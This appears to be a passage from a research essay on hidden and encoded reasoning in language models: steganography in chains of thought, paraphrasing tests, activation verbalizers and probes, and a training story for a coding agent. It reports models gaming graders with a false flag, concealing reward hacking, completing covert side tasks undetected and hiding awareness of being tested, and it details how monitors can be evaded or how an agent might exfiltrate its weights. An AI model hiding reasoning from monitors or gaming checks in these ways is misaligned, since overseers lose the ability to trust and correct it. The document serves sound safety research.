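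By late 2026 these designs were still mostly research. Redwood Research lists several published since 2024, including one that adds several tokens together and one, from 2026, that can carry an unreadable state through an entire long text. It uses hypothetical networks to show how much depth would increase, and it treats a switch by the leading companies as a possibility, not as something that has happened.

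DiffusionGemma, a working system, raises a similar question. It drafts many tokens at once and refines them over up to 48 rounds. How much it hides compared with an ordinary model depends on whether people can read what passes between rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the depth of its hidden computation at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if they can't, and 1.1 times if they can.

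Memory could remove the limit altogether. If a model saves vectors at the end of one task and reads them at the start of the next, its reasoning in each task can build on the last. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that there is then no bound based on the network's size and the length of its text. Notes saved as ordinary text would not have this effect.

### Repeated layers in GPT-6 Astra

A less drastic change is to run the same layers several times before writing each token. The model still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens. Engineers call this a looped transformer, or recurrent depth. The idea dates from 2018, and several small open models use it.

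In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an innovative technique had improved Astra's performance but would make the model reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the technique was recurrent depth, which loops the model's computation through the same layers. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that people can't read.) Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but did not deny that the model used loops. If he is right about the depth, Astra is far from a model that reasons in vectors. But Redwood Research estimates that even a doubling of depth equals years of growth in ordinary designs.

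It is disputed whether the loops made Astra harder to monitor. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to greater intelligence, not architecture. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, similarly argues that a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. Raschka adds that GPT-5.6 Luna needed 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, but nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable.

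This explains the shorter text but doesn't remove the concern, since a model that needs to write less is doing more of its reasoning where no one can read it. There is also some evidence that better prediction isn't the full explanation. According to Barlark, draganover fitted the trend to earlier models, and Astra then scored about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. OpenAI itself has found that some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. The loops are therefore a plausible contributor, but Astra also differs from its predecessors in other ways, and outsiders can't separate the causes.

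Redwood Research wants companies to disclose the depth of their models. Developers can calculate depth from the design before training starts, which makes it a convenient constraint for a training story, but not a sufficient one. Depth in open models barely changed in the years when large models learned to do computation while processing filler dots, and unwritten reasoning would still improve as a network got better at predicting text, even if its developer never added another layer.

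## Testing a trained model by paraphrasing its reasoning

If a model keeps part of its reasoning in the wording of its text, another model can interfere by rewording the text without changing its meaning. In the soup recipe, a paraphraser might list the vegetables in a different order. The soup would taste the same, but a model that was using the order to keep track of the lamp could no longer do so. This method doesn't work on reasoning that stays inside the network, because that reasoning leaves nothing in the text to examine.

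Developers can use paraphrasing as a defence by rewriting each piece of reasoning before the model reads it back. They can also use it as a test by checking whether performance then falls. Either way, they can destroy a hidden code without finding it first. Anwar and colleagues accept that such a test can therefore detect even perfectly secure steganography.

### How many hidden bits survive

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, proposed the defence and measured how well it works. They first taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo a code. The model answered political questions from users who revealed their views only indirectly, by giving their year of birth and saying whether they liked the president elected when they were a certain age. To agree with a user, the model had to work out the election year and then the winner's party. When it answered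 without first writing out its reasoning, it matched the user's views only 54% of the time, even after fine-tuning.

The researchers then assigned a different bland opening sentence to each of 18 elections and trained the model to start with the right one. Agreement rose to 80% on average, although two of the six training runs failed. Openings chosen at random didn't help, so the benefit came from the information in the choice of opening and not from the extra words. The model hid only one intermediate result, so this is at most a single step of steganographic reasoning.

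To test the defence, they wrote programs that hid random messages in a model's answers, had another model paraphrase the answers, and tried to recover the messages. They estimated how much information got through as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)],

where n is the length of the message in bits and f is the share of messages that arrived intact. The formula treats every other message as completely scrambled. Suppose the message is one of 16 possible openings, which is 4 bits. If half of the messages arrive, about 1.05 bits get through on average. If only one in 16 arrives, which is what guessing would achieve, nothing does.

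Some of the programs had GPT-4 begin in a particular way, claim to be a certain age or include invented acronyms. Others used watermarking, which makes some words slightly more likely than others. Most of the experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the paraphraser, because a strong paraphraser might decipher the code and preserve it. The most effective version was also given the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it.

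Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden message to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. On maths problems, the paraphrased answers kept nearly all of GPT-4's quality advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo. On general requests, paraphrasing lowered the rate at which a judge preferred the answers by 8%.

Invented acronyms were the hardest to remove because the paraphraser often failed to distinguish them from real ones. If the paraphraser and the decoder each independently detect an n-bit message with probability q, about nq(1 − q) bits get through. For a 30-bit acronym that each detects 90% of the time, that is 2.7 bits. Roger and Greenblatt dealt with the worst cases by penalising text that looked suspicious, but a version that avoided looking suspicious still got about 2 bits through.

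"Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning" concluded that encoded reasoning would be mostly useless if paraphrasing left only 3 bits per kilobyte. That seems right for the short answers of 2023, but reasoning models write far more. Recording the ball's position in a five-cup shell game takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so a model that could reliably use the remaining capacity might record one step per kilobyte. A hundred kilobytes of reasoning could then hold a hidden calculation of about a hundred steps.

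The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The programs could use secret keys and complicated procedures that a model might never learn. But a future model might find codes that people wouldn't think of. The researchers also let the defender move last, so they didn't test codes designed to exploit a particular paraphraser's weaknesses.

### Choices that a paraphraser has to keep

A paraphraser sometimes recognises a suspicious choice but can't change it. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime number in cryptographic software. Its digits could carry a message, but a weak paraphraser may be unable to produce another suitable prime. In other cases the paraphraser doesn't know what it can safely change. The order of two function calls might be arbitrary, or swapping them might break the program. Developers could penalise unusual choices, such as by requiring primes from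 a standard library, but this also restricts what the model can write.

These are the same kind of arbitrary choices that Schulz and colleagues found in agent transcripts and used in their packing task. A paraphraser that rewords the packing attempts but keeps their contents would leave the hidden calculation intact. To disrupt that calculation, it would have to draw new random combinations, which amounts to redoing part of the work.

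Training with a paraphraser in the loop could discourage drift away from ordinary language, as *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains, because the model loses reward when the paraphraser can't follow its reasoning. But it could also favour codes that survive paraphrasing. A developer could instead train without a paraphraser and add one only at deployment. If performance doesn't fall, that gives some confidence that the deployed model isn't relying on a code. A developer could also train with one paraphraser and deploy with a very different one, hoping that a code adapted to the first would not survive the second.

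### Two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In 2025 Fabien Roger, by then at Anthropic, used paraphrasing to test whether reinforcement learning had taught Claude 3.7 Sonnet to hide reasoning in its wording. The test worked as follows:

1. Roger collected 10,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning that had led to correct answers, from an early checkpoint of the model.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased them. Its instructions standardised some of the language, and random sampling varied the rest.
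3. Roger took the base model, meaning the network as it was after pretraining, and trained one copy to imitate the original reasoning and another to imitate the paraphrases.
4. Each copy then solved problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, writing its own reasoning from start to finish.

If the original reasoning depended on a code in its wording, the first copy could learn the code, but the second would see only what survived paraphrasing and should do worse. But the two scores were very close.

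As a check, Roger trained some copies of the model to write no reasoning and others to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly, so the written reasoning helped by more than giving the network extra room to compute, which filler dots can also do. Smaller base models scored much lower overall, but paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to their scores either.

Another check deleted words at random from the reasoning before training a smaller model on it. Deleting 5% of the words lowered performance slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it a lot. The effect did not differ significantly between original and paraphrased text. If the originals had contained a fragile code, the deletions should have affected them more. But plain reasoning also becomes hard to imitate when a fifth of its words are missing, and Roger regarded this result as ambiguous.

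Paraphrasing the reasoning in separate pieces gave slightly worse results than paraphrasing it whole. This could be because the piecemeal version destroyed more of a code, or because its style was less consistent. The two results are also not directly comparable, because Roger excluded the roughly 10% of paraphrases whose length differed from the original by more than 25% in the main comparison, but not in the piecemeal version.

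### Interrupting a model while it reasons

A more direct test would be to stop the model after each paragraph, replace that paragraph with a paraphrase and let the model continue. This tests the trained model itself rather than a copy that may have learned to reason differently. It also removes a code in the wording before the model can read it.

In Roger's exploratory experiments, this kind of paraphrasing seemed to distract the model. Just asking Claude to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%. A drop in performance after real paraphrasing would therefore be hard to interpret. The model might be relying on a code, or it might just be confused by unfamiliar text. Repeatedly paraphrasing text that already imitates a paraphrase could do further damage.

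One proposed solution is to train the model first on reasoning in which some blocks are paraphrased, so that the interruptions look familiar. Roger worried that the model could then learn a version of its code that survives paraphrasing. An experimenter could limit this risk by using a different paraphraser for the test, as with the defence. If the model still kept its full performance, that would be stronger evidence than comparing retrained copies.

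### What a small gap can hide

A small difference between the two copies doesn't show that the hidden contribution is equally small, because the paraphraser may have left most of the code in place. Let h be the number of percentage points that the code adds to accuracy, r the share of that benefit that paraphrasing destroys, and g the measured gap. Then

g = r h, so h = g / r.

After reading the paraphrases, Roger judged that they had almost certainly broken at least a fifth of any link between the wording and the later reasoning (r ≥ 0.2). If so, a code could have added at most five times the accuracy gap between the original and paraphrased reasoning (h ≤ 5g). Roger put this limit at about 7 points, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points. Written reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so a code could account for at most about a seventh of the improvement.

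The limit is sensitive to small errors. Each score came from 1,500 questions and had a standard error of about one point. Both copies answered the same questions, so the comparison between them is more precise than that, but each additional point in the true gap would still raise the limit by five points. Roger said that a gap of 5 points in a later model would be very concerning. By the same calculation, a gap of that size would allow a hidden contribution of 25 points, half of what written reasoning adds.

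The calculation also assumes that destroying a fifth of the code removes at least a fifth of its benefit. This assumption would fail if the code contained repetition. Suppose a model records each hidden value in three places, and the paraphraser independently erases each copy with a probability of 20%. It would erase all three only 0.8% of the time, so accuracy would hardly change even if the model depended heavily on the code. The paraphraser would have to destroy much more than a fifth of the copies to produce a noticeable gap in accuracy.

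Roger also acknowledged that a small amount of readable reasoning may provide most of the 50-point improvement, and the rest may add little. In that case, a model might do a lot of hidden reasoning and gain only a few points from it. The share of the improvement in maths scores that comes from hidden reasoning is therefore only a rough guide to whether the model can think about something without revealing it, which is what matters for monitoring.

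### Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic repeated Roger's test on two newer models. The system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview describe much the same procedure:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the result | 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Pieces of mathematical reasoning | 10,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 |
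| Paraphraser | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Test problems | MATH | AIME 2025, a US school competition | An internal maths benchmark |
| Scores of the two copies | Very close | Very similar | Very similar |

Anthropic changed the paraphraser's instructions because the paraphraser in the 2025 test had more often repeated large chunks of the original reasoning. Any hidden code in those chunks would have survived intact, so the change improved the test. The earlier repetition also somewhat weakens the 2025 result.

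In both cases, Anthropic concludes that people can likely understand most of the information the model uses from its reasoning on maths tasks. The evidence supports a slightly narrower claim, that performance doesn't depend on whatever the paraphraser removed. A paraphraser can copy a strange term without understanding it. Concluding that people can follow the reasoning also requires reading it, and Anthropic reports that both models' reasoning appeared consistently understandable.

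The test is expensive, so Anthropic ran it on reasoning from earlier checkpoints rather than from the finished models. It considers this acceptable because most of the reinforcement learning had already happened and because it expects any code to emerge gradually. In Schulz's experiments, however, one model began to complete hidden calculations quite suddenly, which gives some reason for caution. A sensitive enough test might still have caught the slower improvement that came first.

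Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to have publicly reported tests meant to rule out this kind of hidden reasoning. But the contents pages of Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, and Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 in September list no section on encoded content. The June and September cards do list tests of how well the model can control its chain of thought, but these measure a related ability, not whether the model uses a code.

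Testing the newer models would have been more informative. Mythos 5's reasoning sometimes became illegible, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among its most capable models at controlling its reasoning text and completing covert side tasks undetected. Illegible reasoning is also harder to paraphrase. If the paraphraser can't interpret a line of card symbols and skulls, it can copy the line, which preserves any code, or guess at its meaning, which may garble notes that contain no code.

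### How the comparison can mislead

A low score for the copy trained on paraphrases doesn't necessarily mean that the original contained a code. Anwar and colleagues point out that the paraphraser may remove legitimate steps or produce text that is harder for the base model to learn from. It can also change the meaning. In one of Roger's published examples, Claude correctly worked out that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then decided to double-check, and the paraphrase inserted "This is wrong" after the correct answer. Training on many such passages could teach a model to treat correct work as wrong, which would lower its score even if the original contained no steganography.

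Similar scores can be misleading too, because researchers have demonstrated codes that survive paraphrasing. Even an ordinary paraphraser can preserve a code if its changes are predictable. If it always turns numbered lists into bulleted ones and vice versa, a model can learn the reversed code just as easily. Using bullets everywhere would destroy the code, as would choosing the type of list at random. Roger therefore relied on a mixture of standardisation and randomness, but nobody measured how thoroughly it worked.

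A model can also encode information in the meaning of its text, which a good paraphraser tries to keep. It could reword one of the gloomy loan summaries and keep it just as gloomy, so the tone would still convey the applicant's nationality. Similarly, if a model chooses an answer for an unstated reason and then argues for it on respectable grounds, a faithful paraphrase will keep that argument.

The paraphraser might even translate the code into plain language. Both copies could then do equally well, although the original reasoning was coded. This is less worrying for monitoring, since another model can read the code, but reporting that no code existed would still be a mistake. Translation is more likely when the paraphraser comes from the same family as the model under test, as ordinary GPT-4.1 did in the cipher experiment.

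The retrained copies might also never learn the code. Anwar and colleagues note that 10,000 examples may be too few for a base model to pick up a strategy that the original model developed over a long period of reinforcement learning. If neither copy learns it, both will rely on the readable part of the reasoning and get similar scores. Schulz and colleagues later showed that models learn steganographic reasoning slowly, even from worked examples, which strengthens this objection.

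Comparing the copy trained on the original reasoning with the model that wrote it is a partial check. If the copy does nearly as well, the readable reasoning is enough for that level of performance, whether or not the original model also used a code. If the copy does much worse, the cause could be the missing code or the much smaller amount of training. Even a copy that needs no code may have benefited from one indirectly, because the original model might have used a code to find the solutions the copy learned from.

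The most useful addition would be a positive control with a known code. A developer could hide useful intermediate results in the wording of some training examples, run the whole procedure and see whether the copy trained on the originals gains an advantage. Roger and Greenblatt's programs already provide several codes to plant. If the test failed to detect them, a null result on the real model would be only weak evidence against hidden reasoning. If it detected them, the developer would have an estimate of r, at least for those codes, rather than a judgement from reading samples. Measuring the steganographic gap avoids the retraining by giving the text back to the model that wrote it, but it requires a suitable sentinel and question.

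### What a null result licenses

On its own, a null result means that the features this paraphraser removed made little difference to how well a retrained copy solved this kind of problem. The claim applies to the checkpoint that produced the reasoning, and "little" has to allow for sampling error and the possibility that much of any hidden code survived paraphrasing. To conclude that the model had no code that substantially helped it with maths, a developer also has to show that the paraphraser would have destroyed most of such a code and that the copy could have learned it.

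Even this further claim wouldn't show that the model's reasoning contains no hidden messages. A message about sabotaging a later task doesn't affect the answer to a maths problem, so removing it wouldn't change the scores. The test also excluded reasoning that involved tool use, which gives an agent more opportunities to do harm and to hide information.

A model can pass the paraphrasing test and still leave information that a monitor needs out of its reasoning. Alongside its null result, the Opus 4.6 system card reports that on SHADE-Arena the model mentioned the covert side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. It completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts, a higher rate than earlier models had achieved with their reasoning visible. The system card for Mythos Preview, whose training accidentally exposed some of its reasoning to the reward calculation,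 also warns that the likely absence of encoded content doesn't mean the model always writes down what a monitor needs.

In a training story, a null result best supports one claim in the rationale, that heavy reinforcement learning on maths had not made the model depend on a code in its wording that paraphrasing would break. Roger chose maths partly because such a code has a reasonable chance of appearing there. Developers train models on maths extensively, written reasoning helps a great deal, and ordinary English may be an inefficient way to write that reasoning. However, the model in the 2025 test was allowed to reason at length, so the result is weaker evidence about models under strong pressure to be brief. A developer who introduces that pressure, or starts penalising the content of the reasoning, would need to run the test again.

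## Checking the text against the model's internal activity

A developer can recover some of what a model leaves out of its text by examining the model's internal activity. For every token, each layer produces a vector of thousands of numbers, called an activation, and anyone who runs the model can record all of them. If the activations indicate that the model represents its situation as a possible test, but its chain of thought never mentions one, the developer has found an omission that rewording the text could not have revealed.

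Raw activations mean nothing to a person, so researchers have built several tools to interpret them:

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | An activation | A score for one concept that the developer chose in advance |
| Logit lens | An activation from a middle layer | The tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer |
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A short list of active features and their strengths |
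| Activation verbalizer | An activation | A description in English |
| Activation oracle | An activation and a question | An answer in English |

### Features and descriptions

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

where b is a constant vector, the d's are the directions, called features, and the a's are their strengths. For any one activation, nearly all the strengths are zero. Training finds directions that rebuild activations well, without any labels. People or models then look at the texts in which each feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "number ending in 91".

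*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its internal features indicated that it had already worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on this number more than on the tool's result.

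A sparse autoencoder can miss a concept that is not in its dictionary, and someone still has to decide what a set of features means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a plain-language introduction to the newer method of that name, describes the outputs of sparse autoencoders as complex objects that trained researchers must interpret carefully.

An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes what an activation contains in a few short passages, without using the dictionary. It receives the activation in its prompt, in place of a word. Most earlier models of this kind learned from examples whose correct descriptions researchers already knew, which limited what they could learn to report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained theirs to describe activations whose correct descriptions nobody knew.

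### Decoding a cipher without the key

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested whether a model's internal activity can reveal what it is reasoning about when its written reasoning is encoded. None of the open models they tried could reason coherently in a cipher when asked, so they trained one to do so. They collected a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's responses to about 85,000 prompts and encoded the reasoning in ROT-13, which shifts each letter thirteen places. Fine-tuned on these examples, the model reasoned in ROT-13 and answered in English.

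The test had 50 questions. One asked for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, so the model had to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. Its coded reasoning named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%.

Fang and Marks decoded the reasoning with the logit lens, which takes the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into token probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer. In the middle-to-late layers, the lens tended to produce the English for the word the model was about to write in cipher, and the match was best at layer 58 of 80. The researchers ran the lens over each transcript at that layer, dropped repeated words and low-confidence tokens, and got strings such as "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". A small language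 model rewrote these fragments as a readable paragraph, and a larger one scored from 0 to 10 how closely the paragraph matched the true reasoning.

Fang and Marks describe the accuracy as substantial, but they plot the scores without giving numbers. Accuracy was much higher at layer 58 than at layer 40, and dropping low-confidence tokens improved it significantly further. They also built a probe for Sally Ride from plain English text. Probes of this kind read highest where the coded reasoning reached the person or place they were built to detect, so a developer could search coded text for a known concept without decoding it.

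This was a favourable setting, as Fang and Marks acknowledge. The fine-tuning taught the model to write a letter-by-letter translation of what it would have written anyway, so its middle layers could keep working much as before. A code that emerged during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English word for word, and the activations might move away from English too. The cipher was also undisguised. If a model instead hides its reasoning in a soup recipe, the word it is about to write really is "carrots", so the logit lens could be accurate and still reveal nothing about the lamp.

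### A false flag in a training transcript

Anthropic used its verbalizer when it audited Claude Mythos Preview before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce one case from the system card, in which the model used a macro in a training task that prohibited them and set a variable called No_macro_used to True at the top of its script. The verbalizer's output mentioned a grader and described the variable as a trick to mislead it. None of this reasoning appeared in what the model wrote.

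A monitor could have caught the false variable by reading the script closely, but only the internal reading suggested a motive, which is harder to check. Verbalizers confabulate, producing false details with no sign of doubt. Given a text about Korean historical records, one verbalizer produced the false detail that the text referred to a particular chronicle.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other means. But they derived these rules from claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text itself, so applying them to claims about a model's motives is an extrapolation.

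A second experiment tested more directly whether a description captures something that drives behaviour. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbalizer's description, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used a companion model to turn both versions back into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activation at a single token made it give odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random vector. This is good evidence that the description identified a cause of the answer, although the behaviour was fragile and apparently didn't appear in the public version of the model.

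### Suspicions that the model doesn't write down

Researchers can change how realistic a test is and see whether the verbalizer's descriptions change, since they can't directly check whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. In ordinary coding sessions, this happened in 2 of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

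The method also missed suspicions that the model did express. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own text did. Sampling explains part of this gap. If a suspicion shows up at 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing it. But descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it, so the absence of a suspicion from a verbalizer's descriptions is weak evidence that the model had none.

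The choice of layer can matter just as much. Anthropic trained a copy of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in a reward model and to conceal that it was doing so. Descriptions from a verbalizer for a layer just before the middle of the network revealed this motive and sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study from which the model had learned about the flaws. Descriptions from a verbalizer for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them. An auditing agent using the earlier layer's verbalizer could identify the root cause without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder for that layer did not reliably help.

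### Descriptions written for another model

A verbalizer's description is itself text produced by training, so it may also contain a code. The risk is real because of how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the verbalizer. It turns an activation h into a description z, and the companion model, called the reconstructor, turns z back into a vector. Training reduces the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The verbalizer earns more reward the smaller this error is.

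The formula closely resembles the round-trip loss that led CycleGAN to hide photographs in maps. It doesn't require z to be true, readable or even related to the activation. A private code would earn more reward if it helped the reconstructor recover more of the vector. In some early training runs, the text did degenerate into garble while the reconstruction kept improving.

To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalise the verbalizer for straying from its starting style. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says that the initial training prevents descriptions that the reconstructor can use but people can't understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think only that it stops the models from slipping into code immediately, and that enough optimisation pressure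 would probably produce a code eventually. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) treats the verbalizer and reconstructor as a case of emergent communication, in which two systems develop a shared language because their training rewards them for passing on information.

A code should be harder to learn here than in CycleGAN, because the verbalizer receives only one score for each whole description. But the reconstructor also trains on every batch of descriptions, so if the verbalizer's wording varies with the activation, the reconstructor can quickly learn to use that variation.

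Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by altering finished descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect didn't grow during training. This is reasonable evidence against a code in the wording. The test is more direct than the one Roger ran on Claude's mathematical reasoning, because the altered text goes to the model that would have learned the code rather than to a newly trained copy.

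Removing contradictory claims did more harm to the reconstruction, as did cutting each description to two or three sentences. The harm may also have grown late in training. The researchers point out that both changes remove information, so a worse reconstruction isn't clear evidence of a code. Lost information explains the result for the summaries well. The contradictions deserve more suspicion, because if two incompatible claims both help the reconstructor, at least one false claim is helping it.

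The researchers' tests of single claims also suggest that false statements can carry information. Deleting a false claim that was related to the text worsened the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, although the results were noisy. An innocent explanation is that a claim naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still indicates roughly what the text is about. Even so, such a detail helps the reconstructor while misleading a human reader, much like the invented but consistent account that the Alignment Research Center feared its reporter would give. Translation into French would not remove the information, because it is in the meaning.

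Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a complete description either. The verbalizers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, up from 30% to 40% after the initial training. The reward weights each fact by how far it moves the activation, regardless of how much it matters for safety. Leaving out a secret that accounts for 0.1% of the variance would lower the share explained from, say, 70% to 69.9%.

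A verbalizer could also fail by guessing the text from the activation and describing that text, without reporting anything else the activation contains. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with three copies of one model, each trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. The same verbalizer, with no further training, gave three different answers when the copies processed identical text, so the differences must have come from the activations.

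*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked the model Qwen3-8B to infer facts that a text doesn't state, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. The paper tried 32 ways of asking, and with almost all of them Qwen did better from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions evidently contained information that the model didn't give when asked. However, the verbalizer that wrote them is a full language model, and it might have drawn some of the conclusions itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry about this because the verbalizer would then be describing thoughts that the original model never had.

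### Training against an internal detector

Probes are cheap enough to run on far more text than a verbalizer can. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in its task. The company built probes that detect the signal in real time. A developer with such a probe may be tempted to use it in training, with a reward such as

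R = r_task − λ (w · h),

where w is the direction the probe measures and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training can increase R by stopping the cheating. It can also leave the cheating alone and change how the network represents it, so that w · h stays low. The probe measures one direction among thousands, which leaves plenty of room for the same information elsewhere.

Penalising a confession in the chain of thought creates the same problem, but it may be worse inside the network. A model has to find a new code for its chain of thought by trial and error, as the coin-flip experiments showed. But if the training algorithm can differentiate through the probe, it can calculate how every weight affects the probe's reading and lower the reading directly. A new probe might find the signal in its new place, but the developer needs examples of the cheating to train one, and these are harder to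 collect once the old probe has stopped detecting them.

The same applies to verbalizers. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Anthropic's method, raises the concern that rewarding benign-looking descriptions would encourage models to satisfy the reader. A verbalizer that the developer retrains on the changed activations might stay partly accurate, since the reconstructor must still be able to rebuild the activations from its descriptions. A fixed verbalizer could keep producing benign-looking descriptions of a model that had learned to represent its plans differently.

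Using a detector only to choose between finished models creates a weaker form of the same pressure. Suppose a developer tries 100 changes to the training process. Five stop the cheating, and another five only move its signal to where the probe doesn't detect it. If the developer picks at random from the ten models that the probe no longer flags, there is an even chance that the chosen model still cheats. As with chain-of-thought monitors, the developer can keep one detector informative by leaving it out of every training decision.

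### From full explanations to working monitors

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitors that read activations more urgent. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate incidents including cyberattacks by its models on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

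Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

Verbalizers also take a lot of compute. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Agents routinely produce longer transcripts. A developer can use probes, which take little compute, to choose which passages to examine, but the verbalizer will then mostly describe passages that a probe has already flagged for a known kind of misbehaviour.

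## A worked training story for a reasoning model

Monitors, paraphrasing tests and verbalizers all miss some hidden reasoning, so developers who rely on a model's text have to combine these methods with what they know about the model's training and abilities. They can do this with a training story, such as the one below about an imaginary coding agent that repairs software inside an AI company.

The agent receives a bug report x, writes reasoning z and takes actions y, such as editing files and running commands. Training raises the expected value of the reward R(x, y), which is 1 if the repaired program passes a thorough set of tests and 0 otherwise. Another language model monitors the reasoning and the actions. Its verdicts never affect the reward, but in deployment it checks each command before it runs and can block it. The agent's weights are stored on the company's servers, and the company's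 greatest worry is that the agent will copy them to an outside computer.

### What the text has to carry

The obvious training goal, "a model that writes readable reasoning", is too weak because it describes how the text looks but not how the model uses it. An agent could meet this goal with a clear and accurate account of the bug and still use its choice of variable names to work out a route past the company's network defences.

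Requiring the agent to write down everything relevant to safety would be too strong. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools revealed that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write anything about it.

A workable goal specifies what the text must carry and what may stay unwritten:

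- The text carries the intermediate results of every chain of more than k dependent steps that affects the agent's actions. The agent uses these results in their ordinary meaning, so it would act the same way if somebody replaced a passage with an accurate paraphrase.
- Recalled facts, habits, hunches (including a suspicion of being tested) and chains of up to k steps may stay unwritten.

Here k is the length of the longest chain that the agent can complete inside its network. This goal describes how information moves through the model and requires no assumptions about what the agent wants.

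The goal is desirable because even an agent trying to escape would have to write down parts of a long enough plan. Suppose copying the weights past unfamiliar defences takes d dependent steps. If d is 40 and k is 10, the agent has to write down an intermediate result at least every ten steps, which leaves at least three pieces of its plan in the text. In general, it leaves at least d/k − 1 pieces, rounded up, which is zero if d is no greater than k.

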